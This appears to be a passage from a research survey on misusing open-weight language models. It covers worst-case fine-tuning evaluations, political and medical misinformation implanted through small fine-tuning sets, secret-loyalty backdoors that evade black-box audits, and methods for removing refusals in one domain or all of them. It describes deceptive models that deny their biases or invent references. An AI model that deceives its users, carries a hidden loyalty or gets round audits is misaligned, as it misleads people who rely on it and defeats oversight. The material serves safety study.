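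Other measures leaned towards a modest benefit. Of the people with models, 68.8 percent succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55.3 percent of the others, a difference just short of statistical significance. Those with models also got further on average, with higher completion rates on 21 of the 22 steps the team tracked. An analysis added afterwards pooled all the tasks and estimated that having a model multiplies the chance of success on a typical task by 1.42, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62.

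The same kind of help has much larger effects on computer-based tasks. According to *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), access to language models raised novices' accuracy on biology questions and coding tasks from about 5 percent to over 17 percent. On a virology test that SecureBio had also given to gpt-oss, it raised their average score from 0.051 to 0.277. To explain the difference, Hong and colleagues suggest that novices may not know enough to recognise a wrong answer, and they found that the models frequently got genetic sequences and reagents wrong. Both groups in their study named YouTube as their most helpful resource, perhaps because much laboratory skill is easier to show than to describe.

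The trial both supports and weakens the view that capability is what matters. It confirms that access to a knowledgeable model is far from enough to produce a finished result, so counting refusals alone exaggerates the danger. But it gives equal reason to doubt that a few extra points on a biology benchmark, like those that separated gpt-oss from its rivals, would make any difference to a novice in a lab. Hong and colleagues warn against using their result to estimate worst-case risk. They tested models from summer 2025, without malicious fine-tuning, on people with four hours of training in how to use them. An expert who can spot a wrong answer might gain much more.

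### Marginal risk and a rising baseline

Wallace and colleagues did not fine-tune the rival open models and gave them fewer tools, so their comparison sets an attacker's best version of gpt-oss against ordinary versions of DeepSeek, Kimi and Qwen. They concede that this underestimates what the rivals could do, but argue that the mismatch mostly favours gpt-oss, so any model that still beats it is more capable. That argument works for their question of how much gpt-oss adds, because fine-tuning the rivals would have raised the baseline and made the addition look even smaller. But without that fine-tuning, nobody learned how dangerous the baseline itself was. According to Dombrowski and colleagues, the published reports for Meta's Llama, Alibaba's Qwen and DeepSeek's models showed no sign of tests with the safeguards removed.

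That becomes a larger problem when each developer compares its model with the last one released. Suppose every new release raises the best open score by three points, and every developer considers three points negligible. After ten releases the score has risen by 30 points, although no developer reported a significant increase. Something similar happened on a small scale when OpenAI tested gpt-oss. At first the company compared it mainly with DeepSeek R1-0528, and SecureBio found the fine-tuned gpt-oss generally better. Then Qwen 3 Thinking and Kimi K2 came out and OpenAI added them to the comparison. The lead largely disappeared, so the marginal risk of gpt-oss fell even though its abilities had not changed.

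Wallace and colleagues foresee this drift and say that developers should also consider absolute risk. OpenAI did so by asking whether gpt-oss could reach High. An absolute limit is the right remedy, but it works only if outsiders can see it. METR found that OpenAI had not published clear criteria for High. The company told METR that it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" in biology and chemistry but did not disclose them. The lack of published criteria matters because o3, the safe reference point, was close to the limit. METR notes that o3 had already beaten the expert baseline on three of OpenAI's four earlier biology tests. OpenAI was also treating a newer system, ChatGPT Agent, as High in biology by the time it released gpt-oss.

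It is also unclear whether the attack was strong enough to be called a "worst case". Wallace and colleagues say it may have fallen short because their training sets were small, their tools were basic, and they didn't try further pretraining on documents that OpenAI had filtered out. METR reviewed the methods under a nondisclosure agreement and could recommend only changes that OpenAI could make within 14 business days. It was not asked to consider richer actors. METR's example of such an actor is a biology start-up that retrains the model heavily for legitimate work and then publishes the weights, which would give the added skill to people who could never have paid for it. OpenAI says it acted on 11 of the 22 recommendations it received from METR and two other reviewers. What counts as a worst case depends on the attacker's budget and patience, so this one is best read as a serious attempt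 by a capable team working to a release date.

### Worst-case tests since gpt-oss

In 2026 the company Thinking Machines ran a similar test on Inkling, an open-weight model released on July 15 (*Inkling Model Card*, 2026). Hugging Face's *Welcome Inkling by Thinking Machines* puts its size at about a trillion parameters, more than eight times that of gpt-oss-120b. Thinking Machines' *A Safe Path to Open Weights* describes fine-tuning Inkling and a smaller sibling to comply with harmful requests, then testing them on chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and cyber tasks. It reports that the altered models provided no new uplift and remained comparable to open models already available.

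This test is less thorough than the one for gpt-oss. The company describes training the models to stop refusing, but doesn't describe any training to make them more skilled in a dangerous field, and it gives no scores. Willison, a software developer who writes about language models, found the model card much shorter than he had come to expect from American laboratories. The test probably shows that removing Inkling's refusals uncovered nothing dramatic, but it can't show how far an attacker with good data and a large budget could take the model.

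Thinking Machines' reasoning about marginal risk is in one respect more careful than OpenAI's. It calls a finding that a model does not advance the dangerous frontier "important but not sufficient", and it also considered whether Inkling might make existing capabilities easier to use, for example by accepting images and sound or being easy to customise. Benchmark comparisons can miss this, because two models with the same score may differ greatly in how much they help someone who photographs a failed experiment and asks what went wrong. The gpt-oss models handle only text, which OpenAI counted as a limit on their use in laboratories.

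In *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, a joint work of the safety organisation Concordia AI and the Chinese developer Z.AI, Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) argue that the largest open models are mainly open to misuse by well-resourced attackers, because running and fine-tuning them takes so much computing power and expertise. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, by contrast, fits on a single 80-gigabyte graphics processor. Even with the largest models, one well-resourced attacker could publish the altered weights for others to use. Tse and colleagues also want developers of open-weight models to set lower capability thresholds for action than developers of closed models do, since no one can monitor or withdraw weights after release.

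The baseline capability of models has also risen. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy* cites an estimate by the research institute Epoch AI that open models trail the best closed models by six months to a year. In April 2026, as Thinking Machines recounts, Anthropic reported that its closed model Claude Mythos Preview had found thousands of unknown vulnerabilities in major operating systems and browsers and written working exploits without human guidance. If the lag holds for hacking, open models could match that between October 2026 and April 2027. The reassuring cyber result for gpt-oss depended on the model using its time badly and stopping too soon. The same 264 exercises might improve a model without those weaknesses much more. Wallace and colleagues expected that even small open models could eventually reach High if progress continued at a similar pace.

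Agreement that developers should run such tests has grown faster than agreement on how to run them. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) says that assessing the worst case for an open-weight model requires testing it under malicious fine-tuning, but that how to do this rigorously remains unclear. An article from the Combating Terrorism Center at West Point complains that developers still measure safety privately, against their own standards, and need not publish the results. A US executive order of June 2, 2026 told agencies to adopt a voluntary framework for pre-release review and a classified process for measuring advanced cyber capabilities. Developers still largely choose the attacker's budget in these tests, the comparison models and the level of danger that would stop a release.

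## The view that the model's own users are the target

Removing refusals and adding capabilities both help someone who wants to do harm and knows what kind of model they have. On a third view, the most serious objective is a model that seems normal but misleads the people who rely on it. The victim asks an ordinary question, gets a fluent answer and acts on it, and the attacker never has to see the conversation.

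The argument for this view is that one slanted model can advise every patient or voter who uses it, and those people have no reason to complain, whereas someone with an unrestricted model still has to carry out each crime. *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties*, which deals with the most ambitious version of the threat, adds that covert influence over models becomes more valuable as they take on more responsible work, such as supporting military targeting and helping to develop their own successors. The harm in any single conversation is usually far smaller than that of a biological attack, so the argument depends on how many people a slanted model reaches and how long it goes undetected.

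### Bias, misinformation and deception

Suppose a voter asks a model about a candidate's tax plan. A biased model selects and weights true facts to favour one side, perhaps by listing only the plan's drawbacks. A model trained to misinform makes false claims, for example that the plan taxes pensions when it does not. A deceptive model also hides what it is doing, for example by denying that it favours anyone when the voter asks. *Corporate Loyalty* (Finke and Casper, 2026) quotes OpenAI's rules for its own models, which forbid steering users by selective emphasis or by concealing relevant facts.

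An attacker who targets the model's users doesn't need to remove refusals. A question about a tax plan is harmless, so the original model would have answered it, and fine-tuning changes only what the answer contains. The same is true of a model fine-tuned to insert security flaws into the code users request. Intact refusals even help the attacker, because a model that still refuses bomb-making questions appears to have kept its safety training.

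The UK AI Security Institute has trained models to have deceptive habits so that researchers can practise finding them. *Telling FIBS* (2026), which used seven of these models, reports that one silently assumes the user is a woman and tailors its advice accordingly, but denies assuming anything when asked. Another invents plausible references in answers about AI safety and insists that they are real. A third gives uncritical praise to users who seem to work at Anthropic and balanced feedback to everyone else.

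### Fifteen examples about one politician

Pelrine and colleagues gave an early demonstration in 2023 while studying the GPT-4 fine-tuning API. They chose Hillary Clinton as the subject because she had already been a target of information operations. Their dataset held 60 questions about her, split equally between the standpoints of an undecided voter, a voter already against her and a conspiracy theorist. A model wrote a hostile answer to each question. The team trained GPT-4 on 60, 30 or 15 of these pairs together with 2,269 ordinary examples. In the smallest version, the hostile pairs made up less than 0.7 percent of the data.

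They then asked each model 20 new questions about Clinton, which GPT-4 had written without any instruction to be hostile, and had another version of GPT-4 rate the answers:

| Hostile examples in training | Positive answers | Neutral answers | Negative answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (original GPT-4) | 65% | 30% | 5% |
| 15 | 60% | 10% | 30% |
| 30 | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| 60 | 5% | 0% | 95% |

After training on 15 examples, the model gave negative answers to six of the 20 questions, compared with one for the original model. This suggests an effect, but with so few questions the difference could be partly chance. The results for 30 and 60 examples are clear. The training did not harm the model's general performance, and replacing Clinton with Donald Trump gave similar results. Pelrine and colleagues note that a business training a model on its users' conversations could include this much hostile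 material by accident.

They also trained GPT-4 on conspiracy theories, and its truthfulness then depended heavily on the form of the question. The model answered truthfully only 6.6 percent of the time when an open question asked for the truth about a topic, even if the topic was not in its training data. On those unseen topics, it was right 80 percent of the time when asked whether a statement was true, yes or no, and every time when it also had to explain its answer. A tester who asked only for yes-or-no answers with explanations on those topics would have found nothing wrong. The false answers also depended partly on the wording of the open question, since a different wording raised truthfulness on the unseen topics to 60 percent.

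### From one topic to a whole outlook

An attacker may want to shift a model's politics as a whole. Chen, He and colleagues (2024), in *How Susceptible are Large Language Models to Ideological Manipulation?*, collected about 6,000 questions on six subjects in American politics, including immigration, race and science. GPT-4 wrote a left-leaning and a right-leaning answer to each, with instructions not to mention the leaning. The team then fine-tuned Llama-2-7B and GPT-3.5 on about 1,000 answers from a single subject, all leaning the same way, and scored the results on every subject:

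$$S = p_{\text{right}} - p_{\text{left}}$$

Here $p_{\text{right}}$ and $p_{\text{left}}$ are the shares of a model's answers that GPT-4 classed as right-leaning and left-leaning. If 70 percent lean left, 10 percent lean right and the rest are neutral, $S$ is −0.6. The score runs from −1 to 1, so the largest possible shift is 2.

Both models initially leaned left on most subjects. Training on right-leaning answers shifted them by nearly 2 in some cases, and GPT-3.5 moved further than Llama. The slant also spread to other subjects. After training on right-leaning answers about race, GPT-3.5 leaned strongly right on science. For Llama, 100 examples about gender and sexuality were enough to move its answers on race and the economy in either direction. On immigration, where Llama had been fairly neutral, 100 left-leaning examples moved it to about −0.7, but 100 right-leaning ones hardly moved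 it. The effect persisted when the team mixed 1,000 slanted examples with about 52,000 ordinary instructions.

GPT-4 both wrote the training answers and graded the results, so the measured shifts might have come from GPT-4 detecting its own style. Chen and colleagues checked this with the political compass test, a questionnaire of 62 human-written items, and found shifts in the same directions. But their template for eliciting answers includes an instruction to take a clear political position, whether left, right or neutral. Real users rarely ask for that, so the scores probably exaggerate how slanted everyday answers would be.

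Paschalides, Pallis and Dikaiakos (2025), in *Probing the Subtle Ideological Manipulation of Large Language Models*, tried to capture finer distinctions by training Phi-2, Mistral and Llama-3 towards five positions on the American political spectrum. One version's output might support banning fossil fuels immediately, while the next version's might support replacing them over a decade. Part of the training data came from a collection of 250,760 statements by 447 politicians, whom the team placed on the spectrum based on the bills they had co-sponsored. Fine-tuning made the models much better at expressing each position, and explicit instructions about which ideology to adopt gave little further improvement.

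That last result is weak evidence against the argument that anyone who wants propaganda can simply ask an unrestricted model for it, because Paschalides and colleagues worked with base models, which have had little training in following instructions. Assistants like GPT-4 take on a role much more readily.

### False advice about real patients

Medical advice gives a clearer measure of harm than political slant because there are often right and wrong answers. Yang, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial prompt and fine-tuning attacks threaten medical large language models*, took 1,200 real patient notes from one hospital's critical-care units, trained models on 1,000 of them and tested on the other 200. They wanted the altered models to advise against the COVID-19 vaccine, prescribe ibuprofen alongside the blood thinner warfarin, and order unnecessary scans. The training answers had to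 include a plausible medical reason, such as a complication that the patient's condition might cause. For comparison, the team trained other copies on honest answers to the same notes. The table gives the share of patients who received each recommendation, in percent:

| Model | Training answers | Vaccine | Harmful drug pair | MRI scan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Honest | 99.5 | 0.5 | 45.5 |
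| | Altered | 20.4 | 60.2 | 97.0 |
| GPT-4 | Honest | 99.5 | 1.0 | 21.9 |
| | Altered | 2.5 | 77.1 | 85.1 |
| Llama-3.3 70B | Honest | 100.0 | 5.5 | 46.8 |
| | Altered | 12.9 | 94.5 | 98.0 |

The altered models gave some advice that was dangerous for the particular patient, such as recommending ibuprofen for people with kidney disease and MRI scans for unconscious patients with pacemakers.

Medical exams would not have exposed the change. On MedQA, a standard test, the version of GPT-4o trained to prescribe the harmful drugs scored 80.2 percent and its honest counterpart scored 80.8. The biggest difference on any of the three exams was on PubMedQA, where the same pair scored 61.2 and 67.7 percent. But the honest models' scores on that exam ranged from 61.6 to 67.7 percent, so a tester with only one model could not have told from its score whether it had been trained to prescribe the harmful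 drugs.

Yang and colleagues got results similar to fine-tuning by adding a malicious instruction to the prompt, and for GPT-4o's vaccine advice this worked better than fine-tuning. Fine-tuning therefore matters mainly to attackers who don't control the prompt. It also carried over better to new cases. On patient summaries from published articles, the malicious prompt had only limited success in changing GPT-4's vaccine advice, whereas the fine-tuned models behaved much as they had on the earlier cases.

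An attacker can also alter a model's weights without fine-tuning of this kind. *Medical large language models are susceptible to targeted misinformation attacks* describes changing 1.1 percent of a model's weights to implant false biomedical statements. It used a test set of 1,025 such statements, and the model maintained its performance on other biomedical tasks. Someone can also intervene earlier by corrupting the pretraining text. AHRQ PSNet's *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks* (2025), a notice from a US patient-safety agency, summarises a simulation in which a small amount of medical misinformation in a popular training dataset produced harmful models.

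### Loyalty to a hidden principal

The experiments so far fix the slant in advance. Some researchers worry more about a model that serves somebody's interests generally. *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties* says that a model has a secret loyalty when someone has intentionally made it advance the interests of a specific actor, the principal, without disclosing this to its users, operators or auditors. The principal might be a state, a company or an individual. *AI Integrity* (2026) lists hostile states, employees with inside access and executives of AI companies among those who might attempt this. The executives could be tempted if their own systems suddenly became far more capable.

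Any user who raises an open topic will see the behaviour tied to it, and any tester who thinks to ask about that topic can find it. Most users never see behaviour tied to a secret trigger, and a tester is unlikely to find it, because it appears only when the input contains a cue the attacker chose, such as an odd phrase.

In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, Lamerton and Roger (2026) trained three sizes of Qwen-2.5 to encourage users towards extreme acts, such as political violence or sabotage, but only when the conversation showed that the user held extreme views and that acting on them would help one particular politician. No fixed phrase triggers this behaviour, so the model has to recognise the situation however the user words it.

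In test conversations that met the condition, the loyal behaviour appeared about 70 percent of the time at all three model sizes, from 1.5 billion to 32 billion parameters. It appeared in at most 2.5 percent of conversations that were about the intended politician but did not meet the condition, and in at most 1 percent of those about a different politician. Testers who questioned the models without knowing the politician's name found nothing.

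To see how much ordinary conversation had changed, Lamerton and Roger compared the original and altered models using a quantity called the KL divergence:

$$\mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,Q) = \sum_{v} P(v)\,\log\frac{P(v)}{Q(v)}$$

At each point in a text, $P(v)$ is the probability that the original model gives to the next token $v$, and $Q(v)$ is the altered model's. The divergence is 0 if the two agree. Averaged over ordinary chats, it stayed below 0.006. For scale, if the original model were evenly split between two words and the altered one favoured the first by 55 to 45, the divergence would be about 0.005. An average like this suits an attacker because it doesn't show how much the models differ in rare situations.

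The selectivity came mainly from the training data. The set of about 60,000 conversations included examples of the loyal behaviour, along with similar conversations in which the condition was missing or the politician was different, and the model refused. When Lamerton and Roger trained the 7B model on the loyal conversations alone, the behaviour became slightly more frequent, at 77 percent, but it also appeared in 22 percent of conversations without the condition and 19 percent of those about other politicians. The model seems to have learned to favour a type of politician. Chen and colleagues trained their models on slanted answers without contrasting examples, and the slant spread in much the same way.

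An implant therefore needs a consistent slant on the target and ordinary answers elsewhere, above all on subjects close to it. Even when Lamerton and Roger added harmless chat until their own conversations made up only about 3 percent of the training data, the behaviour still appeared 55.5 percent of the time. They kept the number of those conversations roughly constant, so the test shows that dilution doesn't remove a slant, but not that a handful of examples would be enough to create one. In the medical experiments, however, the share mattered a great deal, and some effects kept growing until about three quarters of the examples were corrupt. This is probably because the remaining examples gave honest answers to the same question, which counteract a slant in a way that ordinary text about other subjects doesn't.

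These results also show how far the experiment is from the threat that inspired it. The team trained another copy to respond to a fixed phrase with a declaration of love for the politician, and it did so every time after fewer than 900 examples. The situational loyalty took the whole training set and still failed in three conversations out of ten. In freer conversations led by an automated tester that knew both the politician and the condition, the loyalty appeared only 40 to 50 percent of the time. The implant also breaks a refusal, though only in one narrow situation, because the original model would normally refuse to encourage violence. An implant that gave slanted voting advice would not have to break one.

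Forethought's *ML research directions for preventing catastrophic data poisoning* describes a much more capable version, a model that constantly uses all its strategic understanding to advance one person's interests and passes that loyalty on to the systems it helps build. It says the danger becomes catastrophic only once AI systems match human experts at AI research. *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs* argues that three conditions must hold at once for such a model to be both trainable and capable of catastrophe. One is that the principal can train the loyalty in at all, which Lamerton and Roger have shown only for a single, narrowly defined behaviour.

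### Whether users would notice

An obvious objection is that people would catch a model like this, because they compare answers and consult other sources, and journalists test popular systems. *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties* recounts one such case. In July 2025, xAI's Grok 4 was found to be consulting Elon Musk's stated views before answering some politically sensitive questions. xAI acknowledged the behaviour and called it unintended.

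We don't know how often ordinary users would notice, because none of these experiments tested an altered model on people who didn't know about it. The closest to a human test is a check that Chen and colleagues ran on their training data. A volunteer who knew American politics well labelled 180 of the slanted answers as left, right or neutral. The labels matched the intended leaning about four times in five, which suggests that an informed reader can spot such slant even when the text names no party. But the volunteer was looking for it and could compare answers from both sides.

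Yang and colleagues asked GPT-4 to tell the clean medical answers in their study from the malicious ones, and it was right less than 1 percent of the time. Random guessing should do far better, so GPT-4 probably accepted nearly every malicious answer as sound. The unaltered models also disagreed widely. GPT-4 recommended the vaccine to every patient in the test, while Llama-2 70B advised against it for all but 8 percent of them, usually citing poor health or a weakened immune system. A patient who is advised against vaccination therefore can't tell from the advice alone whether someone tampered with the model.

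*How to train your model organism* (Wang and Bau, 2026) provides better evidence for the objection. A model organism is a model that researchers have deliberately given a fault in order to study it. Wang and Bau re-examined two published collections of model organisms and found that their chat quality and the naturalness of their written reasoning had dropped substantially. Exam scores like those in the medical study can miss this kind of damage. Users might well find such a model clumsy and abandon it, which would limit the harm even if nobody identified the slant. Attackers could probably reduce this damage. On a new set of models with demographic biases in clinical reasoning, Wang and Bau found that some training methods preserved normal behaviour better than others.

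A slant is also hard to detect from one conversation. Finke and Casper report that some AI systems play down their own makers' controversies more than those of other companies, which a user would discover only by asking about several companies and comparing the answers. The GPT-4 model trained on 15 hostile examples still gave positive answers about Clinton 60 percent of the time. If its answers were independent, a voter who asked two questions about Clinton would have about an even chance of seeing nothing negative.

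## Can one domain be unlocked while other refusals stay?

Some attackers want to unlock only one harmful domain. In domain-selective unlocking, they train a model to help with malware, for example, while it still refuses requests about explosives, fraud or self-harm.

Unlocking one domain is a distinct threat only if harmful training can be kept from spreading to others. If it always spreads, anyone who tries to unlock one domain will remove refusals in general, and a tester can detect this with almost any harmful question. If a trainer can confine the effect, the altered model will pass most safety tests. For example, Qi and colleagues' 330 harmful instructions fall into eleven equal categories. A model that complied in one category and refused in the other ten would give harmful answers to only 9 percent of the instructions. A tester who tried five at random would have about a 62 percent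 chance of seeing only refusals.

Like other forms of concealment, unlocking only one domain mainly helps people who must get a model past an inspection or persuade others to use it. It also has legitimate uses. For example, a hospital laboratory might want an assistant that answers questions about pathogens frankly but still refuses to help with fraud.

### Training on one kind of harm opens the others

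The clearest evidence that harmfulness spreads across domains comes from an experiment by Kabir and Tiganj. They rewarded a model for violating a safety policy in its answers to eight prompts from one AIR-Bench category, such as deception, privacy, or violence and extremism, then tested it on 16 categories. They repeated this for six training categories, and the resulting models averaged about 4.6 out of 5 for harmfulness, scoring only slightly higher on the category they had trained on than on the rest. The pattern held for both Qwen and Llama, and the main exception was the models trained on privacy prompts. Models trained on different categories were also more similar internally to one another than to the original model.

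This is good evidence of what happens by default, but much weaker evidence of what a careful trainer could achieve, because nothing in the training favoured a narrow result. The judge rewarded violations of a general policy, and no example rewarded a refusal. A model that learned to comply with everything would earn the same reward as one that learned to comply only with requests for deception. The privacy exception suggests that compliance may spread less from some fields than from others, but with eight prompts per category and no repeat runs, it could also be due to the particular prompts used.

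*Trained on Harm, Still Refusing* (Tian, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports a related effect in coding models. The team trained three copies of Qwen2.5-Coder-7B on 300 harmful examples each. Two of the training sets dealt with hacking and malicious code, while the third contained general harmful instructions with compliant answers. On three benchmarks of requests for harmful code, the copy trained on general examples complied most often, at rates of 98.5, 91.6 and 97.2 percent. A provider that screened uploads only for malicious code would have accepted the training set that produced the most compliance with these requests.

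However, the comparison doesn't isolate subject matter, because the three sets came from different sources and may differ in how blunt the requests are or how fully the answers comply. It also shows general training removing refusals in a particular field, whereas selective unlocking depends on whether training in a particular field removes refusals everywhere else.

Another experiment by Tian and colleagues shows how easily a tester could misjudge which refusals remain. They trained the coding model on one of the hacking sets and gave it 110 requests from HarmBench, a standard collection of harmful requests. In 83 cases the model began with a refusal but then produced harmful content, even when its initial probability of refusing was above 90 percent. A tester who looked only at the opening words would have counted those 83 answers as refusals. Testers therefore need to check complete answers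 before claiming that a model has kept its refusals in other fields.

### Shared weights for harmful answers

One possible reason for the spread is that a model uses partly the same parameters to produce harmful answers of every kind. Orgad, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism*, looked for such parameters by removing them. They gave each weight $W_{ij}$ a score:

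$$I(W_{ij}) = W_{ij}\cdot\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial W_{ij}}$$

Here $\mathcal{L}$ is the loss on harmful answers, and the derivative is the rate at which that loss changes as the weight grows. The score estimates the effect of setting the weight to zero. For example, a weight of 0.5 with a derivative of −0.2 has a score of −0.1, so removing it would raise the loss by about 0.1 and make the harmful answers less likely. The team removed the weights with the most negative scores, except those that mattered for ordinary tasks. Removing about 0.0005 to 0.001 percent of the weights, or 40,000 to 80,000 in an 8-billion-parameter model, greatly reduced harmful answers and largely preserved general ability.

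They then chose the weights using one type of harm and tested the model on another, discarding prompts that fit both types, such as a request for malware that steals personal data. Removing weights chosen from malware answers also substantially reduced hate speech, instructions for physical harm and adult content. The weights chosen from malware and from physical harm overlapped considerably, but the weights for harmful answers had almost no overlap with those for answering trivia questions.

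Orgad and colleagues point out that this shows the weights are necessary for harmful answers, not that they are sufficient. Removing them could stop harmful answers in every field even if each field also had its own separate control. The tests also bypassed the models' refusals, so these weights help to produce harmful answers once a model has started to comply. Refusing depends largely on other weights. To unlock only one field, a trainer would have to switch off refusals in that field separately, and the pruning results don't show whether this is possible.

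Safety training may tie different harms together. In models without it, the team couldn't remove harmful answers without losing much of the model's general ability. The two became more separable as training went on, but in saved versions of OLMo-3-7B, the separation extended beyond refusals only after developers had trained the model to prefer better answers over worse ones. Perhaps a model that learns to treat malware, hate speech and explosives as one forbidden category also comes to handle them with the same internal mechanisms. That would make it easier to unlock all of them at once and harder to unlock only some, but the study didn't test this directly.

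Another experiment in the paper suggests, by contrast, that learning a bad behaviour in one field and spreading it to others can depend on different weights. Training a model to give bad advice in one field, such as medicine or finance, can make it misbehave broadly, an effect called emergent misalignment. Orgad and colleagues removed a small set of weights before such training. The models still learned to give the bad advice, but they misbehaved substantially less in other fields. The removed weights were not the ones behind harmful answers, so the result is only an analogy for refusals.

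### Different refusal directions with the same effect

A model may also have more than one kind of refusal. Abliteration removes the refusal direction, which is the shift in a model's activations when it is about to refuse. Adding that shift instead makes the model refuse more, even when the request is harmless. If each field of harm had its own independent direction, an attacker could remove one and leave the other refusals in place.

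Researchers compare two directions $a$ and $b$ by the cosine of the angle between them:

$$\cos(a,b) = \frac{a\cdot b}{\lVert a\rVert\,\lVert b\rVert}$$

Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026), in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, calculated directions for eleven kinds of refusal. Six concerned safety or content policy, including hate speech and help with crime. Four concerned requests that were too vague or beyond what a model can do, and one concerned harmless requests that look dangerous. In Gemma-2-9B, the cosine between two of these directions was typically 0.4 to 0.6, where 1 means they point the same way and 0 means they are at right angles. Several pairs were close to right angles.

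The directions nevertheless had much the same effect. Adding any of them made the model refuse harmful and harmless requests more often, at similar rates. The choice of direction mainly changed how the model refused, for example by citing a policy or asking for more information.

Removing a direction is closer to what an attacker would do. When Joad and colleagues removed the direction for safety refusals, the models stopped refusing across the safety benchmarks. Only refusals unrelated to safety, such as declining to say what the model ate for breakfast, partly survived, at rates of roughly 30 to 50 percent. That is fewer than one might expect from the geometry, because if two directions have a cosine of 0.5, removing one leaves three quarters of the signal along the other.

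The team attributes this to a common core shared by all these refusals. They used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that splits activations into many simpler features, only a few of which are active at once. Many features were active in several kinds of refusal, while others appeared only in particular kinds and affected the style. This fits the category experiment, in which unlocking one kind of harm also unlocked nearly all the others.

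Khindkar and Povarova (2026), in *Refusal Register is Causally Steerable*, had more success in separating refusals. They looked for two components in Gemma-2-9B, one for requests for harmful content and one for questions about the system prompt. The two directions were about 75 degrees apart. The researchers then switched off the 250 features most closely linked to each component and counted refusals:

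| Features switched off | Refusals of harmful requests | Refusals to discuss the system prompt |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% |
| Linked to harmful content | 55% | 100% |
| Linked to the system prompt | 95% | 35% |

The middle row shows a real but partial selective unlock. Compliance with harmful requests rose by 0.85 on a scale from 0 to 5 (95 percent confidence interval 0.30 to 1.50). The change in the last row is smaller than it looks, because the model mostly replaced formal refusals with evasive answers and disclosed little more than before. Each figure is based on only 10 to 20 prompts.

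The result is little evidence about whether dangerous fields can be separated from each other, because a question about the system prompt is not a second kind of harm. Joad and colleagues likewise only partly separated safety refusals from refusals for other reasons. Separating chemical weapons from fraud would be a harder test. But both teams added or removed fixed signals, whereas fine-tuning can change any of the parameters and teach a model to respond differently depending on the subject, so a trainer might manage a separation that these edits can't.

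### R1 1776, an openly declared topic unlock

In February 2025, the AI search company Perplexity released *R1 1776*, a prominent attempt to unlock one group of topics in a large model. It is a version of DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese open-weight reasoning model with 671 billion parameters. DeepSeek-R1 avoided questions about subjects such as the Tiananmen Square massacre or gave the Chinese government's position. Perplexity said openly that it wanted the model to answer such questions factually. The purpose was not harmful, but the technical task resembles that of an attacker who wants to unlock some topics and preserve the rest of the model.

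Neowin's *Perplexity releases open-source R1 1776 reasoning model without China censorship* relays Perplexity's account of the procedure. Human experts identified about 300 topics that the Chinese Communist Party is known to censor. The company built a classifier to recognise these topics in several languages and used it to select 40,000 prompts from users who had agreed to let the company train on their queries. The Decoder's *Perplexity AI removes Chinese censorship from Deepseek R1* reports that the company found getting good answers to these prompts one of the biggest challenges and did not disclose exactly where the answers came from.

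Perplexity tested R1 1776 on its own set of more than 1,000 questions on sensitive subjects, using human annotators and model judges to identify evasive or sanitised answers. The company also reports that the model matched R1 in mathematics and reasoning. The model card gives no results on whether the model still refuses other requests, such as those about weapons, fraud or malware.

*R1dacted* (2025) independently tested R1 1776 on a collection of 10,030 prompts that R1 had censored, and found no censored answers. On a sample of 600 prompts, two model judges compared R1 1776's answers with uncensored answers obtained from the original R1. One judge found the original's answers more accurate in 58 percent of cases, and the other in 62.5 percent. In one example, R1 1776 wrongly described the dissident Qin Yongmin as a student leader in the 1989 protests. These comparisons depend on the judges'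 own knowledge, but they suggest that R1 1776 made up some of what it said about the topics it had become willing to discuss.

*Discovering Forbidden Topics in Language Models* (Rager, Wendler and colleagues, 2025) tested a smaller, 70-billion-parameter version. It used an automated crawler that gets a model to list sensitive topics and then tries several requests on each. A topic counts as refused if the model declines at least half of the requests. At full precision, the model refused none of ten groups of China-related topics. A compressed copy, which stored each parameter in 8 bits, refused all ten. Rounding the parameters brought back refusals that the training was supposed to have removed, which suggests that the training had suppressed them rather than erased them.

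According to Rager and colleagues, a Perplexity engineer confirmed that the company's own service had been running a compressed version of the model. Perplexity had fixed the problem by April 8, 2025. The two studies agree if *R1dacted*, which used the same service, ran its prompts after the fix.

Rager and colleagues also provide the best available sign that other refusals survived, reporting that the models they examined behaved similarly on topics related to illegal activities but differed strongly on politics. However, their topic-by-topic comparison covers the compressed copy of R1 1776, in which the unlocking had largely failed, so it can't show that a fully unlocked copy still refuses requests about weapons or fraud.

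A proper test of the full model would also need the original R1's score as a baseline. *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025) found that R1 already gave harmful answers to 30 percent of HarmBench requests when asked directly. If R1 1776 scored the same, its training would not have made the model less safe, though it would still be far from safe. No such comparison on the full model appears to have been published.

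Even if Perplexity's model kept its other refusals, that would be only modest evidence that attackers can unlock one domain without weakening refusals elsewhere. Perplexity trained the model to discuss history and politics, not to comply with harmful requests, so there was less reason to expect other refusals to weaken. They still could have, because Qi and colleagues found that training on ordinary instructions can weaken refusals too.

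### Why confinement needs two kinds of data

A model fine-tuned only on examples of compliance in one domain could learn to comply in that domain or to comply with everything. The examples fit both behaviors, so nothing in the training favors the narrower one. If refusals share a common mechanism, complying with everything may even be the easier change to make. A trainer who wants to unlock only one domain therefore has to include examples of continued refusal in the others.

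Refusals also spread, which makes the balance hard to get right. *R1dacted* describes an attempt to train a model to censor a single topic. The team added between 1 and 30 censored answers about Taiwan to 1,000 reasoning examples, then fine-tuned copies of Qwen2.5-7B on the result. With 30 added, the model censored 191 of 200 new questions about Taiwan, and its performance in mathematics and science largely held up. But as the number of censored answers grew, the model also became more likely to censor other China-related topics. None of the added examples marked the boundary with a frank answer on a neighbouring topic.

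Safety training on one kind of harm also carries over to others. In *Emergent Alignment and the Projectability of Ethical Personas*, Del Pinal, Lee and colleagues (2026) trained a version of Mistral-7B only to be helpful, then fine-tuned it on 500 ordinary helpful examples and 500 safe answers from a single category, either harassment or illegal acts. They removed anything about weapons from the harassment set and anything about misinformation from the illegal set. The models became safer across HarmBench, including in the categories left out of their training. Including refusals from other fields in a mixture meant to unlock one field could likewise make the model refuse requests in that field again.

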